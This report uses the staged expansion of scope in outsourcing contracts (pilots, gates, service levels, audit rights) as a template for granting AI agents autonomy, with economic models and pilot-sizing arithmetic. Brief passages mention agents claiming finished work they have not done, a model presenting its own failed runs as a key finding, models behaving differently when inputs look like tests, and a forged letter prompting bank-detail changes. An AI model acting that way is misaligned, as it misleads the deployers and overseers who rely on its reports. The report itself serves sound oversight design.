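# Staged expansion of scope in outsourcing contracts as a template for granting AI agents autonomy

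## How outsourced work is handed over, and how AI agents get permissions

Outsourcing means that an organisation (the client) pays an outside firm (the supplier) to do work its own staff would otherwise do, such as running payroll, answering customers' calls or processing invoices. Clients usually try the arrangement on a small part of the work first, then move the rest across in stages. They measure results against written targets and keep the right to inspect the supplier's records and take the work back.

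Organisations now face a similar decision about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting in other systems, such as reading a mailbox, updating a ledger or sending a payment. The organisation that deploys an agent (the deployer) decides which actions the agent may take without asking a person first, and when to allow more. Outsourcing is an obvious place to look for a model because clients have long experience of widening a supplier's scope, meaning the tasks, volumes, sites or decisions the supplier may handle. Several law firms have already suggested borrowing from it.

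### The course of an outsourcing contract

*Guidance on outsourcing* (2014), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides an outsourcing arrangement into four phases. The client decides whether to outsource, chooses a supplier and negotiates terms, transfers the work, and then receives the service until the agreement ends or continues on new terms. Throughout, the supplier is responsible for performing the service, but the client stays accountable for it. If a payroll supplier pays people late, for example, the client still has to answer to its own staff. *ISO 37500* (2016), a journal article named after the standard's number, compares several other versions of the sequence from industry associations and academics.

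**Selection.** The client writes down what it needs, invites bids and picks a firm. Under the Cabinet Office's *Sourcing Playbook* (2026), the British government's guidance for its own departments, officials judge the firm itself, including its finances, separately from its bid. The hardest part may be an earlier step, documenting the existing process: how staff perform it, who makes the decisions and what a good outcome looks like. Whale (2026) makes this point in *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing*, drawing on a career of advising clients at the law firm Baker McKenzie, and adds that putting an AI agent into the same process takes similar discipline.

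A **pilot** is a limited live run of the chosen arrangement before full use. The Cabinet Office tells departments to run one before the full procurement whenever they outsource a service for the first time, which helps them decide what to buy and how to specify it. ISO puts "pilot and handover" much later, as the last step of moving the work, when the client can check whether the supplier is ready to take over.

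During transition, knowledge, systems, processes and sometimes people move from the client to the supplier. The Cabinet Office's *Contract Management Playbook* (2026) warns contract managers that the service will probably start on a different day from the contract, and that its start may depend on the supplier reaching agreed milestones. Such a milestone is a gate, meaning a decision point at which someone must show specified evidence before scope grows. Under the government's guidance, departments should also consider phasing a service in instead of switching everything over on day one.

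Once the service is live, the client measures it against service levels, the performance targets in the contract. In one Cabinet Office example, the supplier must answer 95% of helpdesk calls in business hours within five rings, measured every two weeks. If the supplier misses a target, the client may deduct a service credit from the fee, if the contract allows it. The client can also use audit rights to check charges, performance figures or security. Some contracts add a step-in right, which lets the client take over a failing service, itself or through a third party, while the contract continues. British officials use the term "let and forget" for the habit of neglecting this work after a contract is signed.

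**Renewal or exit.** Near the end of the term, the client extends the contract, holds a new competition or brings the work back in-house. It needs to decide early, because without time for a new competition, it has little choice but to extend. A good contract already contains an exit plan that covers returning data and transferring knowledge. Knowledge is the harder part, because the client's understanding of the process can fade as its people change jobs and the supplier changes how the work is done. ISO lists this loss among the main risks of outsourcing.

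### How an agent gets its permissions

A permission lets an agent take a specific action without asking first. Granting one involves a rule about what the agent may do and a technical setting that makes the action possible. On the technical side, the law firm Stoel Rives recommends in *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI* that each agent have its own identity, separate from any employee's account, with short-lived credentials and only the access its current task needs.

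An agent's software settings can stop matching the rules managers agreed to. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) describes an agent that managers have approved only to draft replies to customers' billing questions. A redesign of the screen then gives the agent one-click sending rights, an authority nobody decided to grant. A written list of permissions makes such changes easier to spot. The sample clause in Vorys' *Agentic AI*, a note from another law firm, sorts an agent's actions into those it may execute alone, those it may only recommend, those it may execute after a person approves, and those it may neither recommend nor execute.

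None of these categories describes how good the agent is. Capability is what an agent can do; permission is what it may do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build a scale on this distinction. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice made by whoever designs the agent. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A much weaker one can run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

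1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them.
2. **Collaborator.** User and agent both plan and both do parts of the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and executes, and asks the user for preferences and direction. The user can request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
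4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password or similar credential, or reaches an action that requires sign-off.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. A deployer can widen an agent's scope by requiring less supervision or by connecting more tools, but only the first changes the agent's level on the scale.

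The scale has no procedure for choosing a level. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Separating Capability from Permission* and offer a procedure from their employer, ExxonMobil. They compare agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a task and still need approval before doing it. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-step scale, and that rating sets a ceiling. A risk assessment then fixes the level the agent may use, at or below the ceiling.

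Both deployed agents that Zheng and colleagues describe operate one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this without step-by-step supervision, but a bad repair can corrupt the systems that depend on the data, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but it only advises, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source of truth and a mistake in sizing equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well. Whether people could check and reverse an agent's work mattered more in these decisions than the agent's skill. Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation of the scheme to future work, so the two cases are evidence that a large company holds agents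 below their capability, but not yet that it picks the right levels.

### Who has proposed borrowing from outsourcing

The fullest proposal is *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (February 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Companies usually buy AI products on software-as-a-service terms: the seller provides access to a platform, and the customer is responsible for whatever it does there. Mayer Brown's lawyers think these terms suit a tool that makes suggestions but suit an agent poorly, because an agent acts on the customer's behalf. They think a closer match is business process outsourcing, where a supplier performs a whole process with its own staff. They adapt six kinds of clause from outsourcing contracts.

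The scope clause defines the service as a set of tasks that the supplier completes using agents, and it contains a written "delegation of authority" that lists what the agents may and may not do. For example, an agent might be allowed to offer a customer an on-site service call but not a refund. "Policy guardrails" accompany the delegation. They govern how the agents operate and specify when an agent must stop and get a person's approval.

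Several other clauses build on that one. The supplier warrants that its agents will stay within the delegation and that their work will meet the professional standard expected of people. It also covers certain third-party claims when an agent exceeds the delegation, unless the agent escalated the action and an employee of the client approved it. Service levels measure outcomes, such as whether the agents process 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order, whereas ordinary software terms measure only whether the platform is running. The client may inspect a log of the agents' decisions. It also owns the input and output data, and the supplier may not train models on that data without consent.

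Mayer Brown intends this for finished services, where the client has little or no influence over how the agents work. Its spectrum runs from these services to general-purpose kits for building one's own agents, and the firm expects most contracts to combine software and outsourcing terms.

A month later, Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) made much the same case, comparing an agent to a contractor, "albeit a nonhuman one". The firm says the seller can either become a true supplier, using an agent to perform the service itself, or keep selling software and add measures such as error rates and turnaround times to the contract. It concedes that such protections are not common in contracts for off-the-shelf agents. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports from practice at Morgan Lewis that sophisticated buyers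 are pushing for service-style terms and that sellers resist some of them, but are slowly conceding where the AI performs critical work. Whale finds no market standard yet.

These proposals come from firms that draft contracts, and neither Mayer Brown nor Faegre Drinker offers data on how the clauses perform once an agent is running. Stoel Rives warns that excellent clauses can give a client a false sense of security if it lacks the people to monitor the agent.

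A bigger gap for staged autonomy is that Mayer Brown's six clauses describe how to delegate authority but include no procedure for expanding it. The firm has borrowed the terms for a service that is already running steadily, but not the pilots, phases and gates that lead up to it. Holmström comes closer with three tiers, in which an agent first advises, then acts when set conditions hold, then completes a defined class of routine work alone. Each move up is a new decision that needs its own evidence.

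### A contract with a supplier, or rules for one's own agent

Writers who compare agents with outsourcing often mean different situations. In the first, a client buys a service from a supplier, which uses agents to deliver it. *AI agents redefining outsourcing* (2025), by the Australian law firm Allens, describes suppliers placing agents at every stage of a client's process and combining them with human experts. This is outsourcing in the full legal sense, with a supplier that has promised a result and a fee that the client can reduce.

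In the second situation, the deployer runs the agent itself and writes rules for its own use. Holmström calls these rules a "delegation contract" but makes clear that this is an internal record of what the agent may do, not a legal agreement. Whale points out that when a company brings work in-house for an agent to perform, it also takes back the risk of errors. The deployer can still copy the procedures of outsourcing, but not the parts that rely on making another firm pay.

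Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers a mixed case, in which an outside integrator designs and builds agents inside the client's own systems and may also run them afterward. The contract is with the integrator, and Mayer Brown advises the parties to agree on who can suspend an agent, change its authority or demand more human review.

### An invented example: paying invoices

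In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, averaging $400 each, from its ordinary suppliers of goods and services (not from an outsourcing supplier). It pays $50,000 a month to have an AI agent handle them. The agent therefore handles $4 million of invoices a month at $5 an invoice, so a single wrongly approved payment of $5,000 equals the fee for 1,000 invoices.

The company plans to widen the agent's scope in four steps:

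1. The agent suggests an account code for each invoice, which is the label that assigns the expense to a budget, and a clerk accepts or corrects it.
2. The agent approves payments of up to $500.
3. The agent approves payments of up to $5,000.
4. The agent changes the bank details that the company holds for its suppliers.

The same software might be able to do all of this on its first day. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the clerk remains the operator in step 1. In steps 2 and 3 the clerk is an approver, who sees only the invoices that the agent may not settle alone, and the two steps differ only in how much money is at risk. Step 4 gives the agent a new kind of action, in which one mistake misdirects every later payment to a supplier until somebody notices.

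The table pairs the main mechanisms of an outsourcing contract with their candidate counterparts for an agent like this one.

| Outsourcing contract | Candidate counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Selection of a supplier | Tests of the agent before it touches live work |
| Pilot | Limited live run, for example on one category of invoices |
| Transition in phases, with gates | Permissions added step by step, each on stated evidence |
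| Service levels | Measured targets for accuracy and speed |
| Service credits | Lower fee where a supplier is paid; demotion (a return to a lower autonomy level) where the deployer runs the agent |
| Decisions reserved for the client | Triggers for human approval |
| Audit rights | Decision logs, and seeded checks (known errors placed among real items to measure how many the reviewers catch) |
| Step-in right | Suspension of the agent while staff or another system takes over |
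| Renewal | Fresh approval after a set period or a change of model |
| Exit plan | Withdrawal of permissions and recovery of data, instructions and logs |

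## Why starting small can work: the economic theory

Giving a new supplier a small job first causes delay and adds the cost of running that job. Economists offer three separate reasons why this can be worthwhile. The client learns how good the supplier is before committing much money. Weak suppliers may stay away if the contract opens with a test they expect to fail. And a supplier that hopes for more work has a reason to do the small job well. Each reason depends on its own assumptions, and an AI agent satisfies some of these better than others. People tend to treat the three reasons as one because a single pilot can have all three effects.

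### What a client learns from a pilot

Suppose that 60% of the suppliers in a market are good and 40% are bad, and that the client can't tell which is which. A full contract gains the client a total of $100,000 with a good supplier and loses it $150,000 with a bad one. If the client signs without a pilot, the expected value is 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $150,000 = $0, the same as not signing at all.

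Now add a pilot that costs 5. A good supplier passes it 95% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, and the client signs only after a pass:

0.6 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.60 × 150 − 5 = 57 − 36 − 5 = 16

This is a rather poor test. It lets most bad suppliers through, and a pass raises the chance that the supplier is good from 60% to only 70%. It still pays for itself several times over, because each bad contract it prevents would have been so expensive.

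Now suppose bad suppliers can raise their pass rate to 90% by special effort, such as putting their best people on the pilot and moving them elsewhere afterward. The sum becomes 57 − 54 − 5 = −2. The suppliers are no better or worse than before, but a pass now raises the client's estimate that a supplier is good only from 60% to 61%. The pilot stops being worth its cost once bad suppliers pass about 87% of the time.

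Special effort of this kind is a known side effect of staging. In *IT Implementation Contract Design*, a study of contracts for installing large business software systems, Wu, Ding and Hitt (2008) note that dividing a project into stages can lead to overinvestment in the early ones, because nobody reaches the later stages without succeeding in the first.

Clients can also spoil a pilot by choosing a task that good and bad candidates do equally well. In a hiring experiment described in *The Inference Cost of Interventions*, participants picked a trial task and then a candidate. Most chose a task that didn't reveal the candidates' quality, although they could have had one that did for a small cost, and they kept making this mistake even with experience and feedback. The paper's explanation is that participants failed to think ahead to what they could infer from the result.

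The information has value only if the client can act on it. Wu and colleagues describe two American drug distributors that installed similar systems at around the same time. FoxMeyer switched over all at once. The project cost more than $100 million, and its failure was a major reason the company filed for bankruptcy. McKesson worked in phases, replaced its lead contractor twice for poor performance, shrank the project when it ran into trouble, and eventually bought FoxMeyer. Two cases are weak evidence, but McKesson's phases gave it chances to change course that FoxMeyer didn't have.

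### Trial orders with unfamiliar suppliers

Even an informative pilot isn't always the best choice. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) works out when it is. The paper starts from interviews with American firms that bought goods in developing countries and often began with a small order. One buyer explained that the manager was what mattered: "I do not invest in plant X but in Mr. Y."

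In their model, a buyer pays a search cost to find a possible supplier. It can then invest in a large project at once, run a small trial, or drop the supplier and search again. The large project needs an investment *I* that the buyer can't recover. It yields π if it succeeds, which has probability *p*, and nothing if it fails. Let *w* be the value of going back to the market for another supplier, and let δ be the discount factor, so that a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today. The three choices are then worth:

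- **Start big:** *p*π + (1 − *p*)δ*w* − *I*
- **Drop the supplier:** δ*w*
- **Start small:** *r*[*p*δ(π − *I*) + (1 − *p*)δ*w*] + (1 − *r*)δ*L* − *c*(*r*)

In the last line, *r* is the probability that the trial reveals whether the large project would succeed, and *c*(*r*) is what the trial costs. A buyer can raise *r* by spending more, for example by ordering something closer to the product it eventually wants or by sending engineers to the factory. *L* is the value of starting small itself, because a buyer that learns nothing faces the same choice again next period. Unlike a buyer that starts big, one that starts small invests *I* only after the trial shows that the large project would succeed, but it has to fund the trial and wait for the result.

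Starting small is best when a supplier looks moderately promising. If the supplier looks good enough, the buyer loses more from the delay than it gains from the information, and if the supplier looks bad enough, the buyer should move on. In the invented market above, with pass rates of 95% and 60%, a pilot is the best choice when between about 51% and 85% of suppliers are good. The client should walk away if the share is lower and sign at once if it is higher.

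Rauch and Watson also find that riskier projects and higher search costs favor a trial. A riskier project here is one with a larger investment, a lower chance of success, and a larger payoff to compensate. When finding another supplier is expensive, the buyer gains less from returning to the market quickly, so it loses less by spending time on a trial.

The model predicts that, among large projects that succeed, partnerships that started small will last at least as long as comparable ones that started big. The cause in the model is selection, rather than trust built up during the trial. Buyers run trials with risky partners whose projects pay especially well if they work, and a buyer with a well-paying project has little reason to replace its partner.

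### Contracts that keep weak suppliers away

In Rauch and Watson's basic model, the buyer is uncertain whether the project will work, and the supplier has no private information. Often, though, suppliers have a fair idea of how good they are and buyers don't. Economists have designed a two-stage contract for buying IT services in this situation. It assumes that many suppliers look equally qualified and that outsiders, such as a court, would struggle to verify how well a project turned out, which makes an ordinary bonus for good results hard to enforce.

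The client offers low pay for a pilot and sets both a performance threshold and the terms of the full project at the start. If the pilot meets the threshold, the client continues to the full project on those terms. Otherwise, it terminates the contract. The supplier accepts low pay on the pilot in return for a chance at the full project, and that chance is worth more to a supplier that expects to pass.

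Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full contract would earn any supplier a profit of 100 and that the pilot pays so little that the supplier loses 75 on it. A good supplier passes the pilot 95% of the time, so it expects to gain 95 − 75 = 20. A bad supplier passes 60% of the time, so it expects 60 − 75 = −15 and doesn't bid. Only good suppliers bid, and the arrangement is worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90 to the client, before any increase in the full fee that good suppliers demand for accepting such a pilot.

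| Arrangement | Chance that a supplier the client signs is good | Expected value to the client |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 60% | 0 |
| Pilot, bad suppliers pass 60% of the time | 70% | 16 |
| Pilot, bad suppliers pass 90% of the time | 61% | −2 |
| Low-paid pilot that only good suppliers accept | 100% | 90, less any increase in the fee |

Special effort threatens this arrangement too. A bad supplier that can reach a 90% pass rate expects to gain 90 − 75 = 15 from bidding, so it stays away only if the effort costs it more than 15. The client could increase the loss on the pilot, but if the effort is free, the loss must fall between 90 and 95 to deter bad suppliers without also deterring good ones, and no real client could set it that precisely.

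Good suppliers accept the low pay because the client commits to the later terms in advance. Without that commitment, a client could wait until a supplier had sunk its money into the pilot and then demand a lower fee for the full project. Suppliers would expect this, and the good ones would refuse as well.

In the game-theoretic analysis, a client does better with this contract than by choosing among suppliers that seem equally qualified. The contract is especially attractive when the client would run a pilot anyway, for example to check that a system is technically feasible, because screening suppliers then costs little extra.

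### Raising the stakes in steps

The two-stage contract has only one point at which scope can expand, but in many relationships the stakes rise repeatedly, and each side may doubt the other. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who jointly set the stakes and individually decide, over time, whether to cooperate or betray. Each knows what kind of partner it is, but the other does not. Only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither partner gains by departing alone) survives a strict condition on renegotiation, and in it the partners start small.

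Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) looks for the equilibria that serve the partners best. These generally begin with small stakes that grow over time, and they quickly separate good partners from bad ones. Two good partners can come to cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, which makes sense if the initial stakes can be small enough that a betrayal does little harm.

The size of the steps matters too. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this in a Beijing laboratory with 256 people, mostly students, in groups of four. In each round, every member chose whether to contribute a set number of points, the stake, to a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone didn't, those who had contributed lost their stake. The members couldn't talk and didn't know what later stakes would be.

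The experiment compared three main ways of setting the stake over twelve rounds, with 18 groups for each. Some groups faced the high stake, usually 14 points, from the beginning. Others played six rounds at 2 points and then jumped to the high stake. The rest climbed by 2 points a round until they reached it. In the last round, all four members contributed in 11 of the 18 groups that had climbed gradually (61%), 6 of those that had jumped (33%) and 3 of those that had started high (17%).

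About 70% of the groups that jumped had been cooperating at the low stake, so their success rate halved in a single round. But the evidence that gradual steps beat a sudden jump is weaker than these figures suggest. Over all six high-stake rounds, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) studied a different game, a prisoners' dilemma played twice. They too argue that the later stakes should be larger than the first, but not too much larger.

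The Beijing players were equals with the same payoffs, but they lacked confidence in one another. A client and a supplier are less equal, because the client takes a risk that the supplier can exploit. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) studies a relationship closer to this one. In its experiment with 684 students, a "sender" chose how far to trust a "receiver", who could honor the trust or take the money. In the baseline version, a sender who withheld trust got 24 points. High trust brought the sender 56 points if the receiver honored it and 0 if not, while low trust brought 32 and 20 in the same two cases. After each round, a pair had a 75% chance of playing another. One receiver in eight was a computer that always honored trust.

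Senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts, starting with low trust and raising it while the receiver kept honoring it. To test whether the small steps helped, Kartal and colleagues ran a second version of each game that offered only high trust or none. In the baseline setting, the pairs captured 46% of the possible joint gain when trust was all-or-nothing and 33% when they could build it gradually. Gradual trust did better in only one of the four settings, by 13% to 1%. In that setting, trust paid the sender less and three of the eight receivers were computers that always took the money. The other two settings showed no significant difference in joint gain.

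Starting small is a form of insurance against an untrustworthy partner, so it isn't worthwhile when that risk is low. In the baseline setting, trustworthy receivers were common enough that the time spent testing them outweighed the losses it prevented. The same reasoning applies to a client choosing among suppliers with strong references.

The experiment also shows that a good record at low stakes can mislead. In the baseline game, 59% of the human receivers honored the sender's trust when it started low, but only 29% did when it started at medium and 24% when it started high. Many receivers said afterward that they had imitated the trustworthy computer at low stakes, hoping the sender would raise them.

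### The prospect of more work

The incentive those receivers responded to also makes honest suppliers work harder. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, measured how strong it can be. A large Italian utility that had been awarding contracts on price alone announced that it would start scoring suppliers' past performance and count the scores in future awards. Compliance rose from 25% to 90% of the items its auditors checked, and every supplier improved.

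Prices didn't change significantly overall. They fell just after the announcement, when suppliers were competing for contracts that would earn them a score, and rose once suppliers had good reputations. Decarolis and colleagues argue that suppliers improved mainly because moral hazard fell. Moral hazard is the temptation to do less than promised when the other side can't easily tell, so on this account the suppliers had been able to do better all along.

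The prospect of a larger contract can work in a similar way. *Auctioning IT Contracts with Renegotiable Scope* models a client that auctions a fixed-price contract and may later negotiate to extend it. This possibility can motivate the supplier to make investments that a contract can't specify, especially when the supplier has strong bargaining power and there is little uncertainty about quality.

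An extension of Rauch and Watson's model gives the condition under which such incentives hold. Let *b* be what the supplier gains from continuing to work hard, *x* what it could gain by slacking now, *z* what it could expect after losing the client, and δ the discount factor. The supplier keeps working hard only if *b* ≥ *x* + δ*z*. Monitoring reduces *x*, and the client needs more of it when *z* is high because a dismissed supplier can easily find another client. Slow, cautious trials by other buyers lower *z* and so reduce the monitoring needed.

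Monitoring and the prospect of renewal can therefore substitute for each other, and whole purchasing systems rely on one or the other. Taylor and Wiggins (1997) contrast an American system of competitive bidding, large orders and inspection on delivery with a Japanese system of small orders, few suppliers, long relationships and no inspections. Suppliers in the Japanese system maintain quality because the buyer has an unwritten promise to renew their contracts if they do. The features of each system reinforce one another, so a client that drops inspections also needs the long relationship that takes their place.

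### Testing the three reasons on an AI agent

**Learning** carries over if an agent's behavior in the test predicts its behavior later. In some ways an agent should be easier to learn about than a supplier. The company in the invoice example can run its agent on thousands of old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows. Until someone changes the model, the software that does the work can also be the same software that passed the test, whereas a supplier's best people may leave after the pilot.

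The prediction can fail for the same reasons as with suppliers. A developer might tune an agent to the kinds of invoices it expects in the pilot, or the model might behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Either could raise a weak agent's pass rate from 60% to 90%, and the effect of that on the pilot's value is calculated above. The trial may also be too different from the later work, which in Rauch and Watson's terms means a low *r*. A year of accurate account codes in step 1 of the example is some evidence that the agent reads invoices correctly. It is very little evidence about the danger in step 4, which is that the agent would act on a forged letter asking it to change a supplier's bank details.

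**Self-selection** acts on the developer, or on a supplier that uses agents to deliver a service. A firm that knows its agent is weak has good reason to avoid a pilot on which it will probably lose money. But a developer may not know how well its agent will handle the company's invoices, and then it can't select itself out. A free software trial may not deter developers either, because one more trial can cost them very little. To deter them, the pilot would have to include something expensive, such as unpaid work to connect the agent to the company's systems. If the company builds its own agent on a rented general-purpose model, there is no bidder to select itself out, and the model's developer may never learn that a pilot took place.

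**The hope of future business** also gives the developer an incentive. The invoice contract is worth $600,000 a year, which is a reason to fix errors quickly and improve the next version, though a weaker one for a developer with thousands of such customers. The model itself receives none of the fee, and there is no reason to assume that the prospect of renewal affects it as it affects a firm. Nobody knows what *b* or *z* would mean for it. The company could write in the agent's instructions that good work will earn wider permissions, but none of these economic models predicts how that would affect the agent's behavior.

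It isn't clear that a deployer should want the prospect of wider permissions to motivate a model to behave well. If it did, the model's clean record at $500 would be weaker evidence of how it would behave at $5,000, just as the receivers' good behavior at low stakes was weak evidence of how they would behave at high ones. If the prospect has no effect on the model, the record is more informative, but the model lacks the incentive that keeps a supplier honest between inspections, and nothing replaces it. In either case the deployer is closer to Taylor and Wiggins's American buyer than to the Japanese one, and a long run of good results is a poor reason to stop inspecting.

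## Pilots: what a limited live run can show

A pilot is worth its cost only if weak suppliers fail it much more often than good ones do. Whether they do depends on what the client decides before the pilot starts: what question it should answer, which cases it covers and how many, and who pays. The Cabinet Office's *Testing and Piloting Services* (2021) gives British government departments detailed advice on these decisions.

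### Three tests that people call pilots

The Cabinet Office uses the word "pilot" for only one kind of test, although people use it for almost any trial. It has other names for the other kinds of test, two of which are relevant here.

A proof of concept shows whether a product works at all, in a test environment. A test-and-learn puts one or more options into live use for a set period so that the department can find out which to adopt, if any, and what needs to change. In one hypothetical example from the guidance, a department tries paying grants to small businesses through prepaid cards for six months in the West Midlands, a fairly typical area. It then uses the results to write the requirements for a new competition.

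A pilot comes last, when the department has already chosen its solution and wants to know what problems a full rollout will bring. In another made-up example, a supplier runs a health education program for six weeks in two areas before expanding it across England and Wales. The health problem is rare in one area and unusually common in the other.

On this definition, a pilot should not be used to compare options or justify the business case. This is narrower than the pilot in the economic models, where the result decides whether the contract goes ahead. Many companies that "pilot" an AI agent probably haven't decided which agent to buy or whether the job suits an agent. They are running a test-and-learn, and should expect to rewrite their requirements afterward instead of moving straight to wider use.

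| Question | Test of an outsourced service | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work at all? | Proof of concept | Sandbox test on old or simulated work |
| Which option is best, and what must change? | Test-and-learn | Run on live work, with the output recorded but not used |
| What will go wrong at full scale? | Pilot | Limited live use |

A sandbox is a copy of the working environment in which mistakes have no outside effect. Zapier, which sells automation software, reports results from a test of this kind in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Each task gives the agent a tiny simulated company, with customer records, an inbox and spreadsheets, and a request that an employee might get. Zapier then scores only the data the agent leaves behind, not its reply. This is sensible because an agent can report that it has finished a job when it hasn't. The company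 in the invoice example could build a similar test from last year's invoices.

Next, the company can give the agent every new invoice while the clerks carry on as before, and store the agent's answers without acting on them. At 10,000 invoices a month, it would have 3,000 results in about nine days. It can also give the same invoices to three agents and compare their answers. Outsourcing has no cheap equivalent, because two call centers can't both answer the same call. The clerks will sometimes be wrong, so somebody has to settle their disagreements with the agents. Because the company doesn't act on the answers, it can't see how staff, suppliers and other systems would respond to them.

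The company can see this only in limited live use, for example by letting the agent approve invoices of up to $500 for one department. The Cabinet Office points out that a pilot also lets the two sides' teams practice working together and tests the performance measures. The company may discover that it has no reliable way to count errors. For example, if the agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier doesn't report it, a six-week pilot could end with no recorded errors.

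### Why benchmark scores can't replace a pilot

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. The company could simply pick the model with the best scores if those scores reliably predicted how well it would do the company's work. The research group Epoch AI tested how well they predict performance on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

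An earlier round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each score was the share of a grading checklist that the work satisfied, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The round's leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

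Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work. Benchmarks often measure progress over older models instead of comparing models with people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks built from paid work and found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that a high score wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job. Real invoices are messier. For example, an order number may be missing because a manager forgot to raise the order, and the agent has to find out whom to ask.

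A single overall score can also hide differences on the tasks that matter to a deployer. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but lost 164 to 167 on software engineering.

A model can rank first overall on a benchmark built from professional work and still do badly in one field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but called it bad at software engineering. A company can use benchmarks to shortlist models, but it has to test them on its own invoices to find out which one handles those best.

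Epoch's own test led it to expand what it lets AI do. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it. The averages leave out some work that AI already does well enough, so a deployer that waited for a high average would have missed the chance to automate that work.

### What to settle before the pilot starts

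The *Sourcing Playbook* recommends piloting first-time outsourcing but doesn't require it, and the Cabinet Office allows exemptions where a pilot isn't practical or beneficial. Under the 2021 guidance, however, a department that wants to skip the pilot on a complex project has to justify this in its business case. For complex projects that are not first-time outsourcing, the guidance recommends a pilot between contract award and rollout.

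The Cabinet Office thinks a pilot is most useful when the scope is large, the change could have unintended consequences, or the new arrangement would be expensive to set up or hard to reverse. It sees less value in piloting an unchanged service, or one where other tests have already removed most of the risk. By these criteria, step 4 of the invoice example, in which the agent changes suppliers' bank details, needs a pilot most. Step 1 barely needs one, since a clerk checks every account code and can easily correct it.

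Before the pilot begins, departments should write down clear success criteria and a scoring method, and decide what to do if it only partly succeeds. The people running a pilot usually want it to succeed so they can get on with the rollout, and after a mixed result they will be tempted to explain the failures away. The invoice company should therefore decide beforehand what counts as an error, how many errors it will accept, and who rules on disputed cases.

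The sample needs as much thought as the criteria. The Cabinet Office lets departments concentrate on the risky parts of a service or on a few places, but wants the sample to represent different circumstances. These aims can conflict. A representative sample of invoices contains few difficult ones, such as credit notes, foreign-currency invoices and poor scans, while a sample full of difficult invoices gives a misleading overall error rate. The company can do both by testing a random sample to estimate the error rate and a separate set of hard cases to find weaknesses, and keeping the two sets of results separate.

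### How many clean invoices are enough

Suppose the agent gets each invoice wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it handles *n* invoices without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 invoices with no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is under 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is under 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. At 10,000 invoices a month, an error rate of 1% would mean 100 errors and a rate of 0.1% would mean 10. If each error lost the whole value of an average invoice, the company would lose $40,000 a month at the higher rate or $4,000 at the lower one, compared with the agent's fee of $50,000.

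A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would then need roughly 4,700 invoices to support a claim of "under 0.1%".

A rule that allows no errors at all is simple, but it also rejects good agents:

| True error rate | Chance of 300 clean invoices | Chance of 3,000 clean invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
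| 0.5% | 22% | almost none |
| 1% | 5% | almost none |

An agent with an error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% target, still fails the longer test about a quarter of the time. The company could reject fewer good agents by running an even longer test that allows a few errors, but this would cost more.

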